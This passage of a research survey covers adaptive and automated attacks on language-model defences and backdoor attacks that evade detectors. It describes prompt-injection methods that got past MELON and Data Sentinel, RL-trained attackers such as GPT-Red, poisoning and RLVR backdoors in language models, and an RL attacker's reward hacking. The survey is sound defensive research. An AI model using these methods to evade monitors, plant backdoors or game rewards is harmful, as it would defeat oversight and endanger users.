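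People, by contrast, are good at this task. Anyone can try a new excuse or a forged note from a manager, whereas nobody can work out by hand which pixels to change in an image. Of the 29 scenarios that both faced, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant in the contest succeeded in every one. An evaluation that uses only automated attacks may therefore miss attacks that a determined person would find.

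It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. For image classifiers, a program can compare two labels. For agents, a program can often check whether an email was sent or a file was deleted. For jailbreaks, researchers usually rely on another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that model can make mistakes or be vulnerable to attack itself.

An attack that optimizes a score can exploit flaws in the scoring. In one version of the test on StruQ, the RL attacker could choose both the target output and the surrounding prompt. It learned to repeat one string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule it out. The contest used AgentDojo's automatic checks but still needed human judges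 for disputed submissions.

Judging errors can make a defense look either stronger or weaker than it is. The 100% results from 2024 depended on GPT-4's verdicts. Later work has added safeguards, such as requiring at least two of three judge models to agree, though judges with the same weakness will still agree on a wrong answer. *AutoRISE* (2026), which also uses several judge models, notes that its judges are commercial systems whose behavior may change between versions, so the same attack could receive a different score a few months later.

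### Can software design an adaptive attack?

In a 2020 study of 13 image defenses, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning. Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested this directly in 2025 with *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of 51 working implementations of published image defenses. They gave language-model agents the code for each defense and asked for 1,000 altered pictures that would fool it. A defense counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures was less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

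The best single agent in their first tests, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51, or about 21%. It had to complete four steps, and the number of defenses it got through fell at each one:

| Step | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on a picture | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that gradients can pass through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
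| Carry out a multi-step gradient attack | 11 |

Many failures were ordinary programming problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. But when a defense had gradients that pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a way around them, the same problem human attackers had solved in 2018. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of a set of 24 simplified versions of known defenses, written as exercises for students.

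A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that several agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the two did about equally well on the exercises. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

Attacks on language models are easier to automate, since a language model can write the attack and read the reply. Even so, Nasr and colleagues had to choose which attack to use against each defense and write a separate scoring function for each defense they attacked with RL. Against Data Sentinel, the RL attacker made almost no progress at first, then improved sharply midway through training, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that the defense worked.

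Agents have since taken over more of the attack design. *Claudini* (2026) gives them a library of existing white-box attack algorithms, the results of each, and a program that tests new ones using a fixed amount of computation. The agents write a new algorithm, test it, add it to the library and start again, with no person involved. The resulting algorithms were compared with more than 30 existing methods and beat all of them.

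In one experiment, the agents developed attacks directly against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety model from OpenAI. In another, they developed general-purpose attack algorithms on three small, unrelated models, and these also worked against MetaSecAlign, even though no one had adapted them to that defense. *Claudini* proposes that every evaluation of a defense should include at least this kind of automated research.

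*AutoRISE* compared attacking agents with different amounts of freedom. Agents that could rewrite the attack program did best, followed by those that could choose from a library of methods, and then those that could only adjust an attack's settings. The attacks also transferred across five model families. Anybody with a coding agent can therefore mount a stronger attack than someone who can change only the wording of a prompt.

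The 2020 claim now looks too strong, at least for language models. Software can search for attacks, train an attacker and invent new algorithms with little human help. But people still decide what counts as success and what the attacker may control, and mistakes in those decisions are harder for an agent to detect than a low score.

### A high success rate can hide a narrow attack

Automated attackers also tend to repeat whatever works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared four automated attackers on AgentDojo in *AUTOPI*. Their own program, AutoPI, works through a catalogue of 34 techniques and 132 variations, writes an injection for each one, and revises those that fail. It can also skip the catalogue and keep revising one good starting injection.

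With 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, revising a single injection broke 67.0% of scenarios, while sweeping the catalogue broke 42.9%. But the sweep's successful injections used 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 20 for revision. The most successful attacker was Climbing the Hill, a model trained with RL against increasingly robust targets. It broke 84.1% of scenarios using as much computing power, including training, as AutoPI's sweep, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority.

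A defense could block claims of authority, and so stop an attacker that relies on them, without becoming much safer. This weakness led to PIPETTE, which rewards an attacker for finding new strategies. Google gives a clear example in a safety report on Gemini 4 that Damianakis and Psounis cite. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general automated attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to a single technique, which disguises injected text as another turn in the conversation. The general attacker could also use that technique, but didn't use it enough.

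In this report's terms, AutoPI is iterative but not fully adaptive. It has access to the user's task and the agent's replies, but not to information about which defenses are in place. Its results therefore can't establish how well a model would resist an attacker who had studied the defense.

### Defenses that have held up better

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes newer detectors that read a model's internal activity, acknowledges that adaptive attacks can bypass most existing guardrails.

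Some new defenses are tested from the start against an attacker that changes its prompts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model that writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises its next attempt. This iterative test is much harder than a fixed list of prompts, but it is adaptive only if the attacking model also receives a description of the defense.

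A different approach limits what an agent can do, whatever it reads. In systems such as CaMeL, the agent plans its actions before it sees any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a new step. Nasr and colleagues did not test these defenses because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The approach is poorly suited to the many useful tasks that require an agent to change its plan after reading something.

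Damianakis and Psounis tested three defenses that restrict an agent's actions: Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. They took injections that had worked on the undefended Qwen model and replayed one in each of 351 scenarios. The injections succeeded again 7.7% of the time with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. A replayed injection is a static attack on the new defense, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. The low success rates are more encouraging because AutoDojo, an earlier automated attack, also succeeded less than 10% of the time against each defense.

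### What the leading laboratories report

The companies that build the largest models now train their own attackers. By December 2025, OpenAI was using RL to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent, as described in its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Its largest effort so far is GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the RL training of a recent production model.

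*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop much like the one Mądry and colleagues used for images. The attacker can change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It drafts an injection, tries it on a defending model, and revises it before submitting it. Training rewards the attacker if the injection works, and the defender if it resists and finishes the user's task. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the final attacker was trained against many defenders at once.

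OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. This seems to contradict the contest in which people beat the search attack, but the contest comparison counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded. Wallace and colleagues also say that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

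OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's message. Another measure was the success rate of a type of attack that imitates the model's reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. That rate fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

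Results were more mixed on attacks kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also ran tests that held back whole datasets and all coding tasks. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each test and 89% in the best case, though grading errors kept some scores below 100%. GPT-Red's attack success rate was below 4% when it could query GPT-5.6 and revise its injections in an exercise modeled on a public contest.

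These results are much stronger than any trained defense achieved in the study of 12 defenses. However, GPT-Red finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6, so it could query the new model but had not learned from attacking it over many rounds. In earlier training runs, the attacker's success rate dropped whenever the defender learned to block a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find new successful strategies in the same way.

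Independent tests of Anthropic's models also show low but not negligible attack success rates. Franco (2026) tried four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models check every apparent success. Static attacks that disguise the wording of a request almost never worked. The strongest iterative search succeeded on 11.5% of requests (about 900) against Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Claude Fable 5.

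On prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis found that none of their four attackers broke more than 6 of 97 scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5. AgentDojo's stock injection broke 4, so hundreds of further attempts per scenario added only 2. Damianakis and Psounis didn't test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because of the cost, and a mid-sized open model generated all of AutoPI's injections.

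Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5 warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". It says that training on one kind of attack taught early versions of the model to recognize injections in tool results, but made them more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted into the conversation.

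## Have defenses against backdoors failed in the same way?

Defenses against backdoors have mostly failed in the same way. Each relies on a property that earlier backdoors shared, and an attacker who knows that property can often plant a backdoor without it. The order of events is different, though, because the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before the defender sees either.

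A backdoor attacker acts first, and the defender can then inspect the model, retrain it or throw it away. But defenders mostly use published detectors, so an attacker can run the same detectors in advance and adjust the backdoor until it passes. How much the attacker can adjust depends on what they control. An attacker who contributes a few training examples can't be sure that the victim's training will produce the intended model. One who runs the training can also shape the model's internal features, and one who delivers finished weights can build in almost anything.

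The main families of defense differ in what they assume about the backdoor:

| Assumption | Defense | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look unusual | Data sanitization | Removes outliers before training |
| Poisoned examples stand apart inside the network | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | Trains a network on the suspect data, then removes examples with unusual internal features |
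| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | Searches for a tiny change that sends every picture to one label |
| The trigger is an odd word | ONION | Deletes words that a language model finds out of place |
| The backdoor can't survive repairs | Pruning, or fine-tuning on clean data | Switches off suspicious neurons, or continues the training |

### Poisoned data that passes the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested the assumption that poisoned examples look unusual. Their attacker aims to increase a classifier's overall error rather than plant a backdoor trigger, but a defender would use the same kind of filter against both attacks. They studied five filters. Some remove examples far from the center of their class or from their nearest neighbors, and another removes examples that a model trained on all the data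 fits badly. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters.

Their own attacker solves a constrained problem:

maximize the test error of the trained model, subject to s(x, y) < τ for every poisoned example (x, y),

where s is the filter's suspicion score and τ is the threshold for removal. A nearest-neighbor filter trusts any example with a few others close by, so the attacker puts the poisoned examples in tight clusters. The center of a class barely moves when someone adds 3% more data, so against a filter that uses it, the attacker looks for the most damaging points on the permitted side of the threshold. An exact solution would take too long to compute. One of the attacks therefore picks a bad classifier first and then works out which examples would lead the defender to train it.

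With the filters running, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a set of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on movie reviews. These results are for simple linear classifiers and an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure.

### Backdoors that blend in inside the network

Looking inside the network seemed more promising. When a network learns a backdoor, it tends to represent the trigger as a strong, separate signal, so poisoned pictures form their own cluster in the last hidden layer. For each label, spectral signatures finds the direction in which the pictures vary most and removes those furthest along it. Activation clustering divides the pictures with each label into two groups and checks whether one is poisoned.

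Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, considered an attacker who runs the training. They added a second network, D, which tries to tell from the internal features H(x) whether a picture contains the trigger. The main network f then minimizes

L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)),

where B(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The minus sign means that the main network does better when D guesses wrong, so training pushes clean and triggered pictures toward the same features. On CIFAR-10, filtering with spectral signatures and then retraining cut the ASR of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but left this one at 97.3%. With activation clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%.

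These results depend on who trains the network that supplies the features. Both filters were originally designed for a network trained by the defender, but here the features came from the attacker's network. A defender who had the same pictures and trained a new network on them would presumably have seen the usual separate cluster. The attack is therefore most worrying for someone who receives an already trained model.

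Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, removed this limitation. Their attacker controls only a small part of the training data, and the victim trains the network from scratch. The attack has two parts:

1. The attacker adds the trigger to some pictures but gives many of them their correct labels. The trigger alone no longer determines the label, so the network has to combine it with the ordinary content of the picture.
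2. The training pictures contain weak and varied versions of the trigger, while the attacker later uses the full version. This makes up for much of the success rate that the correctly labeled pictures cost.

The CIFAR-10 tests covered two versions of the attack, each with 150 mislabeled pictures, and six older attacks. SPECTRE was the strongest of the four filters tested.

| Attack | ASR with no defense | Mislabeled pictures that SPECTRE removed | ASR after removal and retraining |
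|---|---|---|---|
| Six older attacks | 89.0% to 99.9% | 96.4% to 100% | 0.8% to 7.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

Judged by the first row alone, SPECTRE would seem to have nearly solved the problem. Both parts of the attack matter. When the correctly labeled pictures were left out of Adaptive-Blend, SPECTRE caught 67.3% of the mislabeled ones, and the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining fell to 9.1%.

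The attack became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 mislabeled pictures, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger anyway. Even with 150, the network's internal representations of clean and poisoned pictures still did not overlap completely, so a better filter might separate them.

### Triggers that are neither small nor odd

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign that label to every picture. If one label needs a far smaller change than the others, the defender treats that change as the trigger and uses it to repair the network.

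In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ran Neural Cleanse on seven backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. It cut the attack success rate to less than 3% for three of them, including the one backdoored with the small patch from BadNets. For the other four, the rate did not change and stayed between 97% and 99.8%, presumably because the search found nothing suspicious and so Neural Cleanse did not modify the network. One of these four attacks, Blended, mixes a faint image into the whole picture. It was published in 2017, two years before Neural Cleanse, so an existing attack was enough to beat the defense.

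ONION makes a similar assumption about text. Deleting out-of-place words works if the trigger is a rare word or a meaningless string, but a trigger can also be a sentence structure or writing style, which leaves no single word to delete. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted structural and stylistic triggers in four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The structural trigger worked on 84% of new inputs that contained it and the stylistic one on 76%, though the planted behavior also appeared on 12% and 18% of inputs without the trigger, respectively. Kaneko did not run ONION, so these figures don't measure how often such triggers get past it.

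### Backdoors that survive removal

A defender may try to repair a suspicious model without finding the trigger exactly. One way is to prune neurons, starting with those whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered pictures:

| z̄_clean − z̄_triggered |.

Tan and Shokri retrained a traffic-sign network so that the neurons carrying the backdoor had activations about 100,000 times smaller, while later layers still responded to them. The difference between these neurons' activations on inputs with and without the trigger shrank by the same factor, so pruning removed useful neurons instead. Accuracy fell sharply and the attack success rate rose, even though Tan and Shokri had given the defender the exact trigger.

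Newer repairs continue the training in ways meant to erase the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues suspected that these methods only stop the original trigger from working. They looked for a small change Δ to the trigger ξ that would make it work again on all pictures at once. In simplified form, they minimized

Σ L(f(x with trigger ξ + Δ), t), subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where t is the attacker's chosen label and ρ limits the change. The white-box version of the attack follows the gradient, and the black-box version tries random changes. The table shows the average ASR over seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 for four of the six defenses they tested.

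| Defense | Original trigger | Adjusted trigger, white-box | Adjusted trigger, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

A control experiment in the same paper makes these figures harder to interpret. Against networks that had never contained a backdoor, the white-box attack succeeded 85.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 93.9% for the repaired networks. The corresponding black-box figures were 57.0% and 59.9%. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from ordinary adversarial examples.

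The results on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes, are better evidence that the backdoor survives repair. The white-box attack succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean networks and 71.0% on repaired ones. Zhu and colleagues also compared the activity of backdoor-related neurons before and after repair. On a scale from 0 for a clean network to 1 for the original backdoored one, many repaired networks still scored high. A low ASR with the original trigger is therefore weak evidence that a repair has removed the backdoor.

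### Backdoors planted through reinforcement learning

Most defenses for language models were developed for backdoors planted by fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy the attacker's example answers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) planted one through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers to, say, math problems and rewards the correct ones. The attacker can't change the checking program and only adds about 200 prompts, roughly 2% of the training data. Each prompt combines a problem with a harmful request so that refusing the request also forfeits the reward.

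They compared the result with a fine-tuned backdoor in the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, using two language-model defenses. CleanGen replaces suspicious words as the model writes, and CROW retrains the model to make its layers behave more consistently.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | ASR with no defense | ASR with CleanGen | ASR with CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 200 examples | 78.8% | 28.5% | 23.5% |
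| Reinforcement learning, 200 examples | 68.9% | 57.0% | 61.0% |

Guo and colleagues did not design the backdoor to evade CleanGen or CROW, so this is not an adaptive attack. The defenses did much worse simply because the backdoor came from a different kind of training. An attacker who tuned the backdoor to either defense might do even better.

Guo and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes how the model makes decisions, while fine-tuning creates a shallow association that is easier to remove. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The trigger is a long set of instructions that has some effect even without a backdoor. On one benchmark, it raised the attack success rate on a clean 7-billion-parameter model from 2% to 18%, compared with 59% for the backdoored version. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger this long would be easier to spot for someone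 looking for it. The attack also worked on a small reasoning model, so writing out a reasoning trace did not by itself protect against it.

### Why detection needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that every defense has to assume something, because a trigger may be no different from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct label, "cat". After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the classifier toward "cat". They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in the unmodified dataset, so a detector that flags the hats might also flag the tennis balls.

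This is an argument from examples, not a formal proof that detection is impossible. It also doesn't mean that all assumptions are equally good. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

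or how much one more example changes the model. Their detection method has a mathematical guarantee if the trigger has the greatest strength. If it doesn't, they reason, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to single out the planted one. That is fair as a definition of what to look for, but an attacker only needs a trigger that works, not the strongest one. The correctly labeled pictures used by Qi and colleagues deliberately weaken the trigger's link to the target label, which might be enough to violate the assumption.

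### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one construction, which works for any classifier, the attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes the answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures, so no efficient test that only queries the model will find an input on which it misbehaves. This requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the signature check, because it isn't hidden.

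Another construction withstands even full access to the weights, but only for certain simple networks. One of them has the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where training sets the weights wᵢ and the directions gᵢ are random. The attacker follows the training procedure faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers. The directions still look random, but there is a secret vector whose product with each gᵢ is roughly a whole number plus one half. Adding that vector to any input shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer. Telling these directions from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

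The proof doesn't cover deep networks trained by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the fully hidden backdoor would survive further training, though they show that the signature backdoor can. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can also recover the secret vector by subtracting one from the other.

A defender can sometimes neutralize a backdoor that can't be detected. Averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input can cancel a backdoor that depends on a small change to the input. But the defender has to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can prepare a backdoor that uses a larger change.

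### When defense is possible

Goldwasser and colleagues ask the defender to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task, in which the defender receives one particular input and has to decide whether it activates a backdoor. The attacker knows the defender's method, so the attack is adaptive by definition. The game goes as follows:

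1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can train new models on small samples of the suspect model's own answers. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, most samples contain no trace of it, and most of the new models don't learn it. If a majority of them disagree with the suspect model about the input in question, the defender raises the alarm. With unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of being right is

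max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε) ).

The VC dimension of a class of functions F, written VC(F), is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible the class is. Defense works reliably only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one in VC(F) inputs.

A defender with realistic computing power can defend any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues show that defense is impossible for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that programs can be efficiently scrambled to make their workings unreadable. They also give a case in which defense is easier than learning. In a small decision tree with uniformly random inputs, a backdoor has to sit on an unusually long branch, so the defender only has to check the length of the branch that the input follows.

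These results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If attackers could choose it themselves, as real attackers usually can, they could hide a backdoor too easily for the game to be informative. The impossibility result is also about the hardest functions in a very broad class, and doesn't show that ordinary training produces functions like them.

Kaneko reaches a more hopeful conclusion about backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned data. The model has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can recover that rule by running the same training procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, an attacker can't plant it this way.

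Experiments on the four language models fit this argument. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on a long random key, neither side did better than chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender has full access to the model and a representative set of inputs, correctly marked as triggers or not. It doesn't cover how to get these inputs, which is the hard part for a defender who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. Kaneko tried an existing method that searches the model for likely triggers. It worked for triggers made of up to eight separate strings, but most runs failed with ten.

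The theorem also requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs the attacker uses later. The attacks by Qi and colleagues put weak triggers in the training data and use the full trigger afterward, so the theorem does not appear to apply to them.

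## What must a threat model say, and how much should the attacker be assumed to know?

Proofs about backdoors reach different conclusions depending on whether the defender can examine a triggered input, and experimental results depend just as much on such assumptions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates (ASR) across threat models, because the ASR of a backdoor that produces a chosen action measures a different risk from the ASR of a sticker that only degrades performance.

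### A vague claim and a precise one

Suppose the designers of a filter for incoming email claim that it "protects AI agents from prompt injection, even against strong attackers." If a critic gets an injection past the filter, the designers can answer that the critic had too many tries, knew too much, or edited a file that no real attacker could reach. The claim is too vague to settle who is right. Another critic could "break" the filter by rewriting the agent's own instructions, which no email filter could prevent.

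A version that someone can test has to fill in seven parts:

| Part | Precise version of the claim |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the agent send a particular private file to an outside address |
| What the attacker can change | The text of one incoming email, up to 500 words |
| Knowledge | The filter's code, weights and alarm threshold, and the agent's prompts |
| Queries and feedback | 1,000 tries against the agent per task, seeing its actions each time; unlimited use of a private copy of the filter |
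| Compute | No limit |
| Order of moves | The designers release version 1.0 and leave it unchanged; the attacker then writes the emails |
| Success | A program finds the file in the outbox after at least one try; this happens on at most 10 of 200 listed tasks |

An attacker who keeps to these terms and succeeds on 30 of the 200 tasks has refuted the claim. An attack that requires editing two emails falls outside the terms, so it doesn't refute the claim, though the designers' customers would still want to know about it. Carlini and colleagues likewise consider attacks outside the stated threat model useful research, but don't count them as breaks.

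Some parts of a threat model need more thought than the table suggests. The attacker's goal, for example, may cover only one kind of misclassification. A malware detector has to stop malicious programs from passing as harmless, but its designers may not care if someone disguises a harmless program as malware.

Attackers also differ in what they can change, in ways that a single limit ε can't express. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes five situations. The attacker may have to make a change that nobody can notice, preserve the content of a given item, produce something that merely looks unsuspicious, or deliver a payload such as working malware. In the fifth, the attacker can submit anything.

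Work on language models mostly assumes the fifth. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt, and sometimes let the attacker retrain the model too. This makes success harder to define. If any prompt that leads to harmful text counts as a successful attack, then so does asking the model to repeat harmful text the attacker just typed, even though this reveals nothing new.

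*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the number of queries, the computing resources and the time allowed as separate constraints on an attacker's effort. A cap on queries can describe a real system, but a cap on computation is harder to justify. Athalye and colleagues give the example of two defenses that are equally robust, even though attacking one takes one second per picture and attacking the other takes ten.

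### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. A threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, even if the attacker can only send queries.

A defense's design is hard to keep secret in practice. Designers publish papers, employees change jobs, customers receive copies of the software, and an attacker who can send queries may be able to infer the rest from the answers. Once the design is known, the defender can't make it secret again and has to invent another. A leaked key is a much smaller problem because the defender can generate a new one in moments and keep everything else.

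Carlini and colleagues therefore allow a defense to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system can't extract it. New random numbers generated for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A single random vector added to every output doesn't qualify, because an attacker who knows roughly what the original output was can subtract that estimate to recover the vector. The weights of a large model seem to fail the first condition, since replacing them requires retraining the model.

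Secrecy also makes a defense harder to study. Rando and colleagues accept that companies have protected users with complicated, partly hidden systems, but point out that outsiders can't test these systems rigorously. Companies also update them without notice, so a published success rate may apply to a version that no longer exists.

### Three levels of knowledge

When they attacked ten detectors of adversarial examples, Carlini and Wagner considered three kinds of attacker, following earlier work on the security of machine learning:

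| Attacker | What the attacker knows | How to test the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | The classifier, but not that a detector is in place | Run a strong standard attack on the classifier and count how many examples the detector catches |
| Limited-knowledge | The type of detector and how the designers trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | Train a substitute in the same way on separate data, attack the substitute, and try the results on the real detector |
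| Perfect-knowledge | Everything, including the detector's parameters | Design a new loss function that fools the classifier and the detector together |

The limited-knowledge attacker is the closest to Kerckhoffs's enemy, who knows the design but not the key. Carlini and Wagner consider testing against this attacker interesting only if the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded. An attacker with limited knowledge can repeat any attack that works without awareness of the detector, and should fail if an attacker with perfect knowledge fails.

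If the best possible perfect-knowledge attack fails, every limited-knowledge attack will fail too. This does not always hold for the attacks researchers actually run, because gradient masking has made perfect-knowledge attacks weaker than attacks computed on a different network. A failed perfect-knowledge attack is therefore not a good reason to skip the limited-knowledge one.

Some designers took the zero-knowledge test to mean they could assume an ignorant attacker. Carlini and colleagues reject this, calling resistance to such an attacker a "bare-minimum". They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not saying so in the original paper, which used the test only to show that some detectors failed even under the easiest conditions.

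Real attackers often fall between these levels. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that research tends to treat each piece of knowledge as either present or absent. Athalye and colleagues suggest listing the pieces: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the random choices or only their distribution, and the kind of output a query returns. They would always assume that the attacker knows at least the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

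### What secrecy was worth to two defenses

The prompt injection defenses Data Sentinel and MELON both rely on the attacker not knowing something. Nasr and colleagues broke both, but the secret played a different role in each.

Data Sentinel gives a separate language model a random key, tells it to repeat the key, and asks it to ignore the text that follows. That text is the email or web page under suspicion. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has presumably obeyed an instruction in the text, so the system raises an alarm. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, improved on an older version of this idea by making the detecting model easier to hijack. Their training alternates between two steps:

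1. Optimize injections so that they hijack the main model while the detecting model still repeats the key.
2. Retrain the detecting model so that these injections distract it, while it continues to repeat the key after harmless text.

Liu and colleagues' threat model for Data Sentinel follows Kerckhoffs's principle closely. The attacker has the weights of both models and the wording of the detection instruction, and lacks only the key, which the defender can change at will. They reported that Data Sentinel missed at most 7% of injections from existing attacks and raised almost no false alarms. It also did well against three adaptive attacks, as long as the attacker's task differed from the user's.

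Nasr and colleagues tested the detector with two different tasks, judging a text's sentiment and deciding whether it was spam. Their reinforcement-learning attack got past the detector in every case and made the main model do the attacker's task instead of the user's. The model's accuracy on the attacker's task was more than 80%, about the same as with no defense.

The successful text presented the attacker's task as a way of interpreting the user's request, with no obvious command to abandon it. The key was a legitimate secret and the attacker never learned it, but the attack didn't depend on it. Keeping a key secret is useful only if every successful attack requires the key.

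MELON runs an agent twice. The first run is normal. In the second, MELON replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarizing the files that the agent has read. If the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the idea must have come from the files and not from the user. More exactly, MELON raises an alarm if

sim(c, h) > θ

for any action c in the normal run and any action h so far in the second run. Here sim measures how similar the two actions are, and θ is the alarm threshold. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, reported an ASR of 0.32% on GPT-4o for a version that also added a protective prompt, using four existing attacks. Their threat model restricts the attacker to outside material such as websites and emails, and gives no access to what the model reads and writes inside the agent. It doesn't specify whether the attacker knows about MELON.

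Nasr and colleagues filled that gap by testing both cases, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model. With no information about MELON, their search attack had an ASR of 76%. By trial and error, it found injections that worked in the normal run but happened to do nothing in the second run. When they gave the attacking model the paper and the code, it soon found a more reliable method, writing injections that told the agent to behave innocently if its job was to summarize. The ASR rose to 95%.

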